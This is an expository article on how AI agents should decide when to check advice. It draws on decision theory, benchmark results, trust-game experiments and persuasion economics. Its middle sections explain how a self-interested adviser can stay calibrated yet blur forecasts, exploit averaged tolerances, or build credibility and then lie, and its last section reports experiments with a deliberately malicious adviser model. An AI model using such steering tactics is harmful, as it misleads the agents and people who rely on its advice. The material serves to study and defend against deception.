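The left-hand side is a simple case of the expected value of information, which is the expected loss from the best action chosen without the check's result, minus the expected loss when the agent chooses after seeing the result. A check is worthwhile if this value exceeds the loss from running it.

A check has no value if no result could change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a breakdown at 10%, and a breakdown would cost 100. Its only remedy is the usual inspection, which costs 20 and so is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. If a sensor reading would move the estimate to either 5% or 15%, with equal chance, the agent would leave the machine alone in both cases, and its expected cost would be 10 with or without the reading. A better sensor might raise the estimate to 40% one time in five and lower it to 2.5% otherwise. The agent would then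 inspect after a high reading, which would cut its average cost from 10 to 6, so the reading is worth 4.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, trace this principle to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. They also identify the tempting mistake of valuing a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the action already planned. Before the result is known, that reduction always averages zero, because good and bad news cancel out. With the first sensor, the expected loss is equally likely to become 5 or 15, which still averages 10, so an agent that valued checks this way would never buy one.

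### When the check can be wrong

Most checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time when it says "leave it", and a test costs 2 and is also right 90% of the time. The chance of a breakdown is 10% before the test, 1.2% if the test confirms the advice, and 50% if it contradicts the advice. The agent can follow the advice, test first, or pay 20 for an inspection straight away.

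| Cost of a breakdown | Follow the advice | Test first | Inspect at once | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 6.1 | 20 | follow |
| 100 | 10 | 6.6 | 20 | test |
| 500 | 50 | 10.6 | 20 | test |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 20 | inspect |

In the last row, even a confirmed recommendation leaves an expected loss of 122, so the agent would inspect whatever the test showed, and the test is as worthless as it would be with a worthless sensor. Wang and colleagues prove that rising stakes can move an agent through these three responses while its trust stays the same. They studied whether agents should recheck facts in their own memory, and their third response was to decline to act, but the reasoning also applies to another agent's advice. A perfect test that was cheap enough would remain worthwhile however high the stakes.

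Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well agents catch and fix errors in their own work. Ten agents solved tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the researchers replayed each attempt to find out whether the agent's first complete solution was correct. The agents went on to check these solutions 99.5% of the time, but the checks detected only 61% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they detected.

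If the test in the first example, priced at 5, detected 61% of errors and raised no false alarms, it would save 6.1 on average when the adviser is right 90% of the time. The adviser accuracy at which the test breaks even would fall from 95% to about 92%. If the maintenance agent could repair only half of the errors it found and had no other remedy, the test would save about 3, which is less than its price. Luo and colleagues studied agents checking their own work, so checks by an independent agent may be better.

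### Which checks language models buy

Chu and Huang's 324 three-decision scenarios test whether models can make such choices when they know every probability and cost. In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, and the model can delegate each job or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The first and third jobs are of the same kind and the second is different, so only the first job's result helps predict the third. Failure at the third job would cost 12, and its backup costs 3.5. Without the first job's result, delegating the third has an expected cost of 3.94, so the backup is cheaper. If the partner succeeded at the first job, the expected cost of delegating the third is 3.18, so delegating is cheaper. If the partner failed, it is 5.88, so the backup is cheaper. The partner succeeds at the first job 72% of the time, so seeing that result lowers the expected cost of the third job from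 3.50 to 3.27.

| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions right | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | First steps that sacrificed savings to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
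| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Unreadable answers ended a scenario and counted as errors, which lowered the first figure for DeepSeek and Qwen in particular.

The two columns on tests come from 74 scenarios in which the model could test either of two contributors before work began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Testing was best in 42 scenarios and skipping the test in 32. Across all seven models, Chu and Huang counted 108 needless tests, 107 of them of the contributor that would stay. Testing that contributor makes some sense, because evidence about one who may soon leave can quickly become useless. But lasting evidence is worth the fee only if it can save more than that by improving a later decision. In 61 of the 108 cases, the test could not have lowered later costs at all.

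Other tests had some value but cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, a team working on an archive could test a junior source for 0.30. The result would have reduced later expected costs by only 0.046, so buying the test meant an expected net loss of about 0.25. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

The last column covers scenarios in which the best first step had a slightly higher immediate cost but gave the model useful information. In one of these, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes had an immediate expected cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, while reserving both showed only whether at least one route had worked. Sonnet and Haiku chose to reserve both, although the total cost over all three decisions was 9.282, compared with 8.681 for relying on one adviser.

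Chu and Huang also compared seven of these scenarios with versions in which the model could buy the same kind of evidence through an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but in the original versions it never chose the ordinary work step that would have taught it about its partner. Sonnet therefore bought too many tests in some scenarios and gathered too little evidence in others, a combination that a count of how often a model checks would not reveal.

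Models also overpaid for safeguards, as Gemini and Sonnet did in the contract scenario described earlier. All the other models except Sol also changed contracts when the evidence changed, but failed to choose the best one in at least one of the two cases. Such errors occurred 20 times across the 36 pairs of histories.

### Trust as a fall in checking

*Trust Between AI Agents* uses checking as a measure of trust. In its experiments, four agents played a series of games in which they had to escape by submitting a four-part password. Each agent knew the arithmetic puzzle for one part. In every round, an agent could pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve a teammate's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password freed all the surviving agents, and a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, one agent died at random. Agents that escaped scored the coins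 they had left. Three agents ran on the model under test, while the fourth, D, gave right or wrong answers according to a script.

Some models check often even when they have no reason to distrust anyone, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If the model with memory checked less than the version without it, Chen counted the difference as trust.

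| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory and a reliable D | Change | Share of checks aimed at D without memory | Share aimed at D after it failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 24% | 25% |
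| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 26% | 22% |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was always right. The change for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance. These counts include checks of every teammate, so they do not measure trust in D alone. Without memory, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely checked D, so nearly all of their reduction was in checks of teammates that ran on the same model.

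When D failed in the first game and was right in the next ten, the models differed in which agents they checked more. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at D. Opus spread its extra checks across the team, including teammates that had never been wrong. Chen describes Sonnet in the same way, but its total was almost the same as with a reliable D (2.19 and 2.20 checks per game). When D failed twice after three good games, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.87 per game.

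The timing of failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the share was only 24%. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Counting errors would make D equally unreliable in both cases, and giving recent errors more weight would make D less reliable after the later failure. Chen suggests that agents remember a summary of events, and summarize two failures in a row as "D is unreliable". The total number of checks hardly changed between the two schedules, so clustering mainly affected whom these models checked. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model and the reliable condition five times.

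### Whether agents should check everything

Chen argues that requiring agents to check everything is not a safety policy, because the delay may cause them to fail. The main example is Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the games with failures, it made 5.6 checks per game, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. Its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, which made 1.9 checks per game. GPT-5.1 scored highest under every schedule, and Flash scored lowest.

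This result depends heavily on the rules of the game. Suppose an agent has all four coins and doubts only D's part of the password. If it volunteers at once, its expected score is four times the chance that D is right. If it checks first and nobody else volunteers, it has a one-in-four chance of dying and otherwise escapes with three coins, for an expected score of 2.25. Checking is worthwhile only if D is right less than about 56% of the time. In the factory, where a breakdown cost 100 and a perfect test cost 5, checking was worthwhile if the advice was right less than 95% of the time.

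Chen also never required any model to check everything. Flash chose to check a lot, and its indecision may have had other causes. GPT-5.4-mini formed only weak trust but outscored both Claude models when D was always reliable, probably because it made few checks to begin with. D followed a script, so it could not detect that the others had stopped checking and take advantage of it, as an adviser that waits for a high-stakes case to mislead an agent could.

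Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by applying different checking rules to the same agent. One set of tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and another consisted of 2,000 constructed cases. The total cost in the last column is the losses from bad decisions plus the cost of the checks.

| Rule | Harmful actions, AppWorld | Tasks completed, AppWorld | Harmful actions, constructed cases | Total cost, constructed cases |
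|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.0% | 35.5% | 14.2% | 0.68 |
| Check everything | 6.3% | 11.0% | 0.6% | 0.89 |
| Check when the expected value exceeds the price | 7.9% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 0.42 |

Checking everything prevented the most harm in both sets, but the agent completed less than a third as many AppWorld tasks as it did without checks. In the constructed cases, the burden of checking outweighed the harm it prevented. On a third set, ToolSandbox, checking everything let harmful actions through in 24% of cases. The selective rule let none through, partly because it could decline to act when no check could settle a doubt. It acted in 44% of cases, compared with 63% for the rule that checked everything.

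The case for checking is stronger when harm is irreversible. In the constructed cases, a harmful action would have to be roughly sixteen times as bad before checking everything worked out better overall than the selective rule's existing choices. This assumes that all harmful actions are about equally bad, and a selective rule would itself call for more checks at those stakes. Still, some harms, such as wiping a company's only copy of its records, could easily be that much worse than an ordinary mistake. Requiring every check also avoids relying on the agent to judge when to check, which most of Chu and Huang's models did poorly.

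An organisation can compromise by requiring checks only for certain actions. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit that oversight. An organisation could also check trusted advisers at random from time to time to keep their track records up to date. If an adviser is right 97% of the time, a test that costs 5 saves 3 on average, for a net loss of 2. Testing one recommendation in twenty therefore loses an average of only 0.1 per recommendation.

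When an agent can check only some of the advice it receives, choosing what to check can prevent more errors than checking at random. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates error rates for majority votes among nine agents when a verifier can check only some of those votes. Each agent usually had a 20% chance of being wrong, but in 10% of cases a shared fault raised that chance. When the fault raised it to 80%, checking close votes left an error rate of 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for the same number of random checks. When the fault raised it to 90%, checking close votes did worse than random checks (9.98% against 9.41%) because the agents often agreed on the wrong answer by a wide margin. Choosing the votes where a check would reduce the expected error most lowered the rate to 6.73%.

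### Learning from evidence and choosing what to do

An agent can update its trust correctly and still rely on its adviser in the wrong way, as Sonnet sometimes did in Chu and Huang's paired histories. In Chen's game, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to trust D when D was reliable and became suspicious of D after a failure. It scored 3.79 coins when D was always right, almost as many as GPT-5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse.

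Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two sources of error:

total loss = loss from a wrong belief + loss from a wrong choice given that belief

Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of breaking down, and at that risk leaving it alone costs 10 more on average than inspecting it. A model that leaves the machine alone could incur this loss because it estimated the risk at only 15%, or because it correctly estimated 30% but still made the wrong choice.

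Sun and colleagues gave models past cases from which they could infer a probability, then asked separately for that probability and for decisions under nine cost ratios. On the simplest tasks, GPT-5.5 made no errors with medium reasoning but many bad choices with reasoning switched off. As the tasks became harder, models that had handled the simple ones incurred losses mainly because their beliefs were wrong. Training a model to improve its beliefs did not necessarily improve its decisions, and training it on decisions alone improved its decisions but not its beliefs.

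How a choice is presented can also make a model's actions inconsistent with its stated probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet, though the strongest models showed little of this effect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models can fail to turn available beliefs into the best actions, even when they have stated those beliefs, and calls this failure the belief-action gap.

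Giving a model the right probabilities removes errors in its estimates, but studies differ on how much this improves its choices. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), Qwen3-8B looked for a prize in one of three boxes. It could check boxes one at a time before choosing, but each check reduced the value of the prize. With reasoning on, giving it the probabilities raised the share of cases in which it followed the best strategy from 23% to 94%. With reasoning off, the share rose only from 11% to 20%.

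Chu and Huang found much smaller gains when they supplied the probabilities in 24 scenarios. Their models could already work out the probabilities from the stated rules, whereas Ding and colleagues' model had no way to know them. Qwen3.8 27B appeared to benefit most, getting 20 scenarios entirely right instead of 12. But much of the apparent gain came from giving fewer unreadable answers, since it improved on only two of the 39 decisions that had the same history and a readable answer both with and without the probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 24 scenarios without the probabilities and made one mistake when given them.

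When the costs are known, the maintenance agent could ask the model only for a probability and let an ordinary program compare it with the threshold. Any remaining loss would then come from errors in the probability. For a model like GPT-5.5 without reasoning, which often makes poor choices given its own estimates, this could remove much of the loss with no further training.

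## How an adviser can be calibrated and still steer the decision

Suppose the company that runs the forecasting agent also inspects the factory's machines and charges for each inspection. It then earns money from every forecast that prompts an inspection, whether or not the machine needed one. The maintenance agent can test whether the forecasts match observed frequencies, but an adviser with this financial interest can pass that test and still double the number of inspections.

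### Claims that nobody can check

If nothing tested the adviser's forecasts, they would be cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that nobody can verify and that the speaker can falsify without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, in which an adviser can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that when the two sides want somewhat different things, an adviser using cheap talk in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

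For example, a machine might need anywhere from 0 to 10 hours of servicing, with every amount equally likely, and only the adviser knows the figure. The maintenance agent wants to order exactly the right number of hours, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The adviser wants it to order one hour more than the machine needs. If the agent believed exact figures, the adviser would add an hour to each. If the agent expected this and subtracted an hour, the adviser would add two, and so on, so the agent could not infer the true need from any exact figure.

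Two vaguer claims can remain credible. The agent orders 1.5 hours after "up to 3 hours" and 6.5 after "more than 3 hours". When the machine needs exactly 3 hours, the adviser wants 4, and is indifferent between the claims because both orders are 2.5 hours away from that. The adviser prefers the first claim whenever the machine needs less than 3 hours and the second whenever it needs more, so it has no reason to lie. Columbia University's *Cheap Talk* derives such boundaries from this point of indifference. In the servicing example, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the extra hours the adviser wants.

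| Extra hours the adviser wants | Most detailed claims that the agent can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 | the exact figure |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1.3, 1.3 to 4.7, or 4.7 to 10 hours |
| 1 | 0 to 3, or 3 to 10 hours |
| 2.5 or more | none |

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes two extremes: full disclosure is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss. An adviser that earns a fee per inspection wants an inspection whatever the risk, so it would always give the forecast that leads to one. The maintenance agent therefore learns nothing from a single forecast that nobody will ever check.

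### Committing to a disclosure rule

An adviser does better if it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge knows this choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

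Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

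The judge reasons correctly throughout. Her estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30% over all defendants, but the prosecutor can choose how they are distributed. He makes her certain of innocence in 40 of 100 cases and just confident enough of guilt to convict in the other 60. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, exactly as often as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

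The prosecutor's influence depends on his commitment not to change the report after seeing the result. Without that commitment, he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would stop listening. An AI adviser usually makes no such commitment, since its operator can change what it does from one case to the next.

### Blurred forecasts that pass the test

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that a calibration test can replace the commitment. In their model, an adviser knows the true chance of an event in every period and states a probability. The acting agent knows nothing about the process or the adviser's motives and looks only at the record. As long as the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies stays within a set tolerance, the agent believes the next forecast and takes the best action for it. If the gap is too large, the adviser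 incurs a penalty in that period, and the agent stops following it until the record passes the test again. The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time, but slowly enough that an honest adviser rarely fails the test.

They illustrate the test with a place where each day's weather matches the previous day's 80% of the time, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. They compare three forecasters over the same ten days.

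| Forecasts | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (truthful) | 4 days in 5 | 1 day in 5 | passes |
| 60% and 40% (blurred) | 3 days in 5 | 2 days in 5 | passes |
| 100% and 0% (exaggerated) | 4 days in 5 | 1 day in 5 | fails |

The forecaster can keep the blurred forecasts calibrated in the long run by saying 60% on two-thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one-third of the days when it is 20%. It says 40% on all the other days. The true chance on the days labelled 60% then averages (2 × 80% + 20%) / 3, which is 60%. The exaggerated forecasts cannot be calibrated, because no mixture of 80% days and 20% days averages 100%.

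Jain and Perchet prove that this holds generally when the process behaves the same way throughout and its long-run averages converge. An informed adviser can stay calibrated only by making each forecast equal the average true chance of the cases it covers, but it can blend cases with different true chances in any way that meets this condition. The resulting patterns of forecasts are the same ones that a sender with commitment could choose among in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, when the sender knows only the true chances. The adviser's highest long-run payoff therefore equals the highest it could have obtained by committing.

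The proof that an adviser cannot do better by occasionally failing the calibration test assumes a harsh penalty for failure. If the adviser earns a fee for each inspection, Jain and Perchet's condition requires a penalty of more than 3.4 times that fee for each period in which it fails. An agent that did nothing more than ignore a failed adviser would impose no penalty beyond the lost fee, and when penalties are weak, an adviser may prefer to give uncalibrated forecasts.

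### The inspection case

Half of the factory's machines have a 10% chance of breaking down and half have a 30% chance. Only the adviser can tell them apart. As before, an inspection costs 20, a breakdown costs 100, and everyone learns afterwards which machines would have broken down.

An honest adviser forecasts 10% for half of the machines and 30% for the other half. The maintenance agent leaves the 10% group alone, at an average cost of 10 per machine, and inspects the 30% group, at a cost of 20 per machine. Its average cost across all machines is 15.

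If the adviser says 20% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of all the machines would break down. This puts the agent exactly at its threshold, and if it breaks the tie in the adviser's favour, it inspects every machine. The adviser's fees double and the agent's average cost rises from 15 to 20. The agent would also have paid an average of 20 with no adviser, since both options cost that much at a 20% risk.

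The result hardly depends on the tie. To give the agent a definite reason to inspect, the adviser can forecast 21% for all the riskier machines and nine in eleven of the safer ones, and 10% for the rest. It is still calibrated, the agent inspects 91% of the machines, and the average cost is 19.1.

The agent has no swap regret in either version. When every forecast is 20%, swap regret compares the agent's choice only with leaving all the machines alone, which would also have cost 20. When the forecasts are 21% and 10%, the agent takes the cheaper action for each group. As with the pumps and conveyor belts, swap regret leaves out the agent's loss from two kinds of machine receiving the same forecast. That loss is 5 per machine when the adviser always says 20%.

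An adviser can say 20% every time without being able to tell riskier machines from safer ones, but that ability helps it when the average risk is lower. If only 40% of the machines had the 30% risk, the average would be 18%, and an adviser that always forecast 18% would sell no inspections. An adviser that could tell the machines apart could say 20% for all the riskier ones and an equal number of safer ones. The agent would then inspect 80% of the machines, twice as many as with honest forecasts.

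Advisers with other interests blur their forecasts less. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts but keeps users on the site longer with vague ones, because those users stay to do more research. When the true chances are 5% and 95%, the calibrated forecasts that serve the platform best can be 15% and 85%. The more the platform values reputation, the more precise its forecasts become.

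### What a small tolerated error adds

No practical test can require perfect calibration, because even an honest adviser's forecasts will differ somewhat from observed frequencies by chance. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how an adviser would best use a fixed allowance of calibration error. If the adviser's gain depends only on what the agent receiving the forecasts does, the forecasts that serve the adviser best can be too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom, but they are exact in between. Feng and Tang cite evidence that ordinary neural networks also show this pattern, so it does not prove that an adviser is steering anyone.

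Their analysis of a decision with two options fits the inspection case. The adviser gives the threshold forecast to the riskiest machines first and works down until it has used up its allowance. Suppose 20% of the machines have a 30% risk and the other 80% have a 10% risk. Without an adviser, an agent would inspect none of them, at an average cost of 14.

| Adviser | Machines inspected | Real risk of the inspected machines | Average cost to the agent |
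|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 30% | 12 |
| Blurred, no error allowed | 40% | 20% | 14 |
| Blurred, average error of 2 points allowed | 60% | 16.7% | 16 |
| Blurred, average error of 6 points allowed | 100% | 14% | 20 |

A perfectly calibrated adviser can, at worst, make its advice worthless to the agent that follows it. If the calibration test tolerates some error, that agent can end up worse off than with no adviser. In this example, each percentage point of tolerance lets the adviser sell inspections for another 10% of the machines.

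A two-point limit is strict for current models. The lowest calibration error in Nel's test on prediction-market questions was 12 points. The limit is also hard to enforce on a short record. After advising on 1,000 machines, the adviser in the third row would have said 20% about 600 times, and its shortfall of 3.3 points would be only about two standard errors.

A larger allowance does not always hurt the acting agent. Feng and Tang construct a case with four actions in which the agent's expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.25 as the allowance grows to 2.5 points, then rises to about 2.2 at 5 points. Without an allowance, the adviser hides the cases in which an event is certain by blending them with less certain ones. With a larger allowance, it can announce some of the certain cases, which greatly benefits the agent. Just above 5 points, the announcements of certainty become false too, and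 the agent's payoff drops sharply. An agent that does not know the adviser's interests could not use this pattern to choose an allowance.

### An agent that learns from its own payoffs

The acting agent could treat each forecast as a label, ignoring its value, and learn from experience which action works best after each label. It can do this by applying the multiplicative weights method to its actions separately for each label. Jain and Perchet study a class of such learners, which nearly always choose the action with the best total so far. They prove that the adviser can still do at least as well with these learners as it would under the calibration test, and in some cases better.

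In their example, an event has a true chance of 20% in half of the periods and 80% in the other half. The agent has four actions, suited to low, fairly low, fairly high and high chances. The adviser earns 2 when the agent takes the action for low or high chances. When the agent takes one of the two middle actions, the adviser earns 4 if that action turns out to lean the wrong way and nothing if it leans the right way. Under a calibration test, the adviser can average at most 2.

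Against a learner, the adviser uses two labels, "low" and "high", which it applies honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps. By then, the event has followed "low" 20% of the time, so the agent keeps taking the action for low chances although the real chance is now 80%. After one-eleventh of the second half, the event's overall frequency after "low" passes 25%, and the agent moves to the action for fairly low chances. It stays there until the end because that frequency never rises above 50%. The adviser averages 3.2 in those periods and 28/11, or about 2.55, over the whole game.

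The payoffs that Jain and Perchet list imply that the agent averages 6.4 in the first half and 3.6 in the second. Its overall average is 5, which it could have earned with no adviser. It still has no regret for either label, since no single action taken throughout would have earned more. An agent that checked the adviser against a stated 20% would have noticed the swap early, as the frequency moved away from that figure.

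### Credibility built to be spent

The adviser that swaps its labels first makes them useful, then exploits the agent's habit of relying on them. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed this kind of behaviour when an agent does not know whether its adviser is a friend or an enemy. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to be honest for a while. At some point, the enemy may gain more by deceiving the agent. According to Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) summary of later research, the adviser typically builds trust for a period, then destroys it by exploiting it.

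When the adviser lies depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose it earns 1 from each honest forecast and could gain 50 from one lie about the turbine, after which the factory would drop it. It gains more by lying if it expects to make fewer than 50 further forecasts. The risk is therefore greatest when an unusually large case comes up or a contract is about to end. In Sobel's theory, the prospect of future business also gives the adviser a reason to stay honest, so long relationships can work without binding contracts.

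In this simple version, one lie exposes the adviser. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the theory to advisers whose own information is imperfect, such as insiders and market gurus. Even an honest adviser is then sometimes wrong, so a false statement may be a mistake, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. If an honest adviser is right 80% of the time and an opportunist reverses one answer in ten, the opportunist is right 74% of the time. The maintenance agent would need about 180 answers before that difference reached two standard errors, and by then the opportunist would have lied about 18 times.

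An adviser can more easily steer decisions and still pass a calibration test if the test averages error over the whole record. Suppose the test tolerates an average calibration error of 2 points. An adviser with 975 perfectly calibrated forecasts could then report a 1% risk for 25 machines whose real risk is 81%, and its average error over all 1,000 forecasts would be exactly 2 points. The test counts every forecast equally, so those 25 could be the factory's most expensive machines. The agent receiving the forecasts can limit this by testing recent forecasts separately and giving more weight to cases with more at stake. Both changes leave fewer cases to judge from, so chance affects the result more.

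### Remedies and their limits

The factory can reward forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated by paying the adviser more for a lower Brier score. In the inspection case with equal numbers of both machines, the honest adviser's Brier score is 0.15 and the blurred one's is 0.16. That gap is small compared with the fees. If the adviser earns 2 per inspection, blurring brings it an extra 1 per machine, so a calibrated adviser would gain from honesty only if the factory charged it more than 100 times its Brier score. The factory also cannot tell from a score of 0.16 that anything is wrong, because nobody may be able to tell the two kinds of machine apart, in which case 0.16 is the best possible score.

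A rival adviser can show that better forecasts are possible. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that a rule based on several calibrated forecasts can beat every rule based on only one. Suppose two forecasters in the rain example each blur 80% and 20% into 60% and 40%, and choose independently which days to mislabel. When both say 60%, the chance of rain is 68%, and when both say 40%, it is 32%. Someone who should cancel an event only if the chance of rain is above 65% would cancel when both say 60%, but would never cancel based on one forecaster alone. However, an agent can't tell what a pair of forecasts means just from knowing that each forecaster is calibrated, so it needs a record of their joint forecasts. The comparison is also useless if the rivals share an interest, because two advisers that both earn fees from inspections can both say 20% every time.

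The agent's own information is harder for the adviser to neutralise. Suppose the maintenance agent has a sensor that identifies the type of machine correctly 75% of the time. Among the machines that the adviser labels 20%, the risk is 25% after a high reading and 15% after a low one. If the agent inspects only after high readings, its average cost falls from 20 to 17.5, so even this mediocre sensor recovers half of the loss. An adviser that knew the readings could blur its forecasts separately for each reading, but it could not raise the agent's average cost above 17.5 without failing a calibration test for one of them.

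To use its sensor this way, the agent has to learn what each combination of forecast and reading means. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) shows that a forecast trained on past outcomes, with an earlier forecast among its inputs, stays calibrated when one also takes that earlier forecast into account. This requires enough cases with known outcomes, and in a real factory the inspections that the adviser prompts would hide those outcomes. The agent could observe them by leaving some machines alone. When the forecast is exactly 20% and calibrated, these trials add no cost on average, because leaving a machine alone has an average cost of 20, the same as inspecting it.

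The most direct remedy is to remove the payment. The factory could buy its forecasts from a company that sells no inspections, or pay a fixed fee regardless of what the agent does. Benabou and Laroque similarly conclude that financial markets may need to restrict trading by insiders if nobody can easily verify whether their statements are true. A fixed fee removes the adviser's reason to blur its forecasts, but gives it no reason to work hard on them. The factory also can't remove a payment it doesn't know about, and a calibrated adviser's record may show no sign of one. Jain and Perchet leave open which statistical tests, if any, would make truthful forecasts the adviser's best choice.

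## How AI agents respond to deceptive advice

An adviser can deceive by making its calibrated forecasts less precise, without saying anything false, so its record may not reveal the deception. Other advisers deceive more crudely, by arguing for a harmful action or reporting something untrue, which the acting agent can try to detect. Vigilance is the ability to use honest advice and reject deceptive advice. The idea comes from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010). *Epistemic vigilance* argues that people have mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite the risk of being misinformed.

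### Judging the message and judging its source

An AI agent can test the content of advice and judge its source. If a company that sells inspections tells a maintenance agent that a pump needs one because its vibration has doubled, the agent can check the pump's own sensor. It can also consider that the company earns a fee for the inspection. If the sensor is broken, the agent can only judge the source.

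Judging a source involves judging both whether it knows the answer and whether it is being honest. A record of right and wrong answers mostly measures knowledge. Sperber and colleagues consider honesty the bigger problem, because other people's interests rarely match one's own exactly.

An agent that rejects all advice is not vigilant, so counting how often it resists deception is not enough. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate an agent's ability to tell good challenges from bad ones from its general readiness to give in. If H is the share of correct challenges to which it yields, and F is the share of incorrect ones, then

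discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

caution = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. An agent that yields to 90% of correct challenges and 60% of incorrect ones has a discrimination of 1.03. So does an agent that yields to 40% and 10%. The second agent resists far more deception, but only because it is more cautious (0.77 instead of −0.77).

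Basta and colleagues tested how seven models responded when simulated users disputed their answers, so the results concern pressure from users, not from adviser agents. Two GPT-6 models were best at distinguishing correct challenges from incorrect ones, with discrimination scores mostly between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. When users cited a textbook that the model could not look up, five of the seven gave in more readily and four had lower discrimination scores.

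Telling models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when they checked them again mainly made them less willing to change their answers. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama gave in to users who were right from 99% to 38%.

### Helpful and malicious advice in three tasks

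In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how advice from another agent changes what models do. In web navigation, the acting agent followed links between real websites to find a game demo it could download without installing a virus. In online commerce, it chose among four listings for the same kind of item, one of which was a real scam. In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely repaired a security flaw.

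Robinson and colleagues used GPT-5 as the adviser, gave it the relevant answer, and told it to argue for or against the best option in one or two sentences. They told the acting agent only that the message was another player's recommendation. In one purchase, the malicious adviser praised a classic car offered at half the price of its rivals, while the helpful adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low.

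| Model | Success alone | With malicious advice | With helpful advice | Rating of malicious advice | Rating of helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% | −0.65 | 0.89 |
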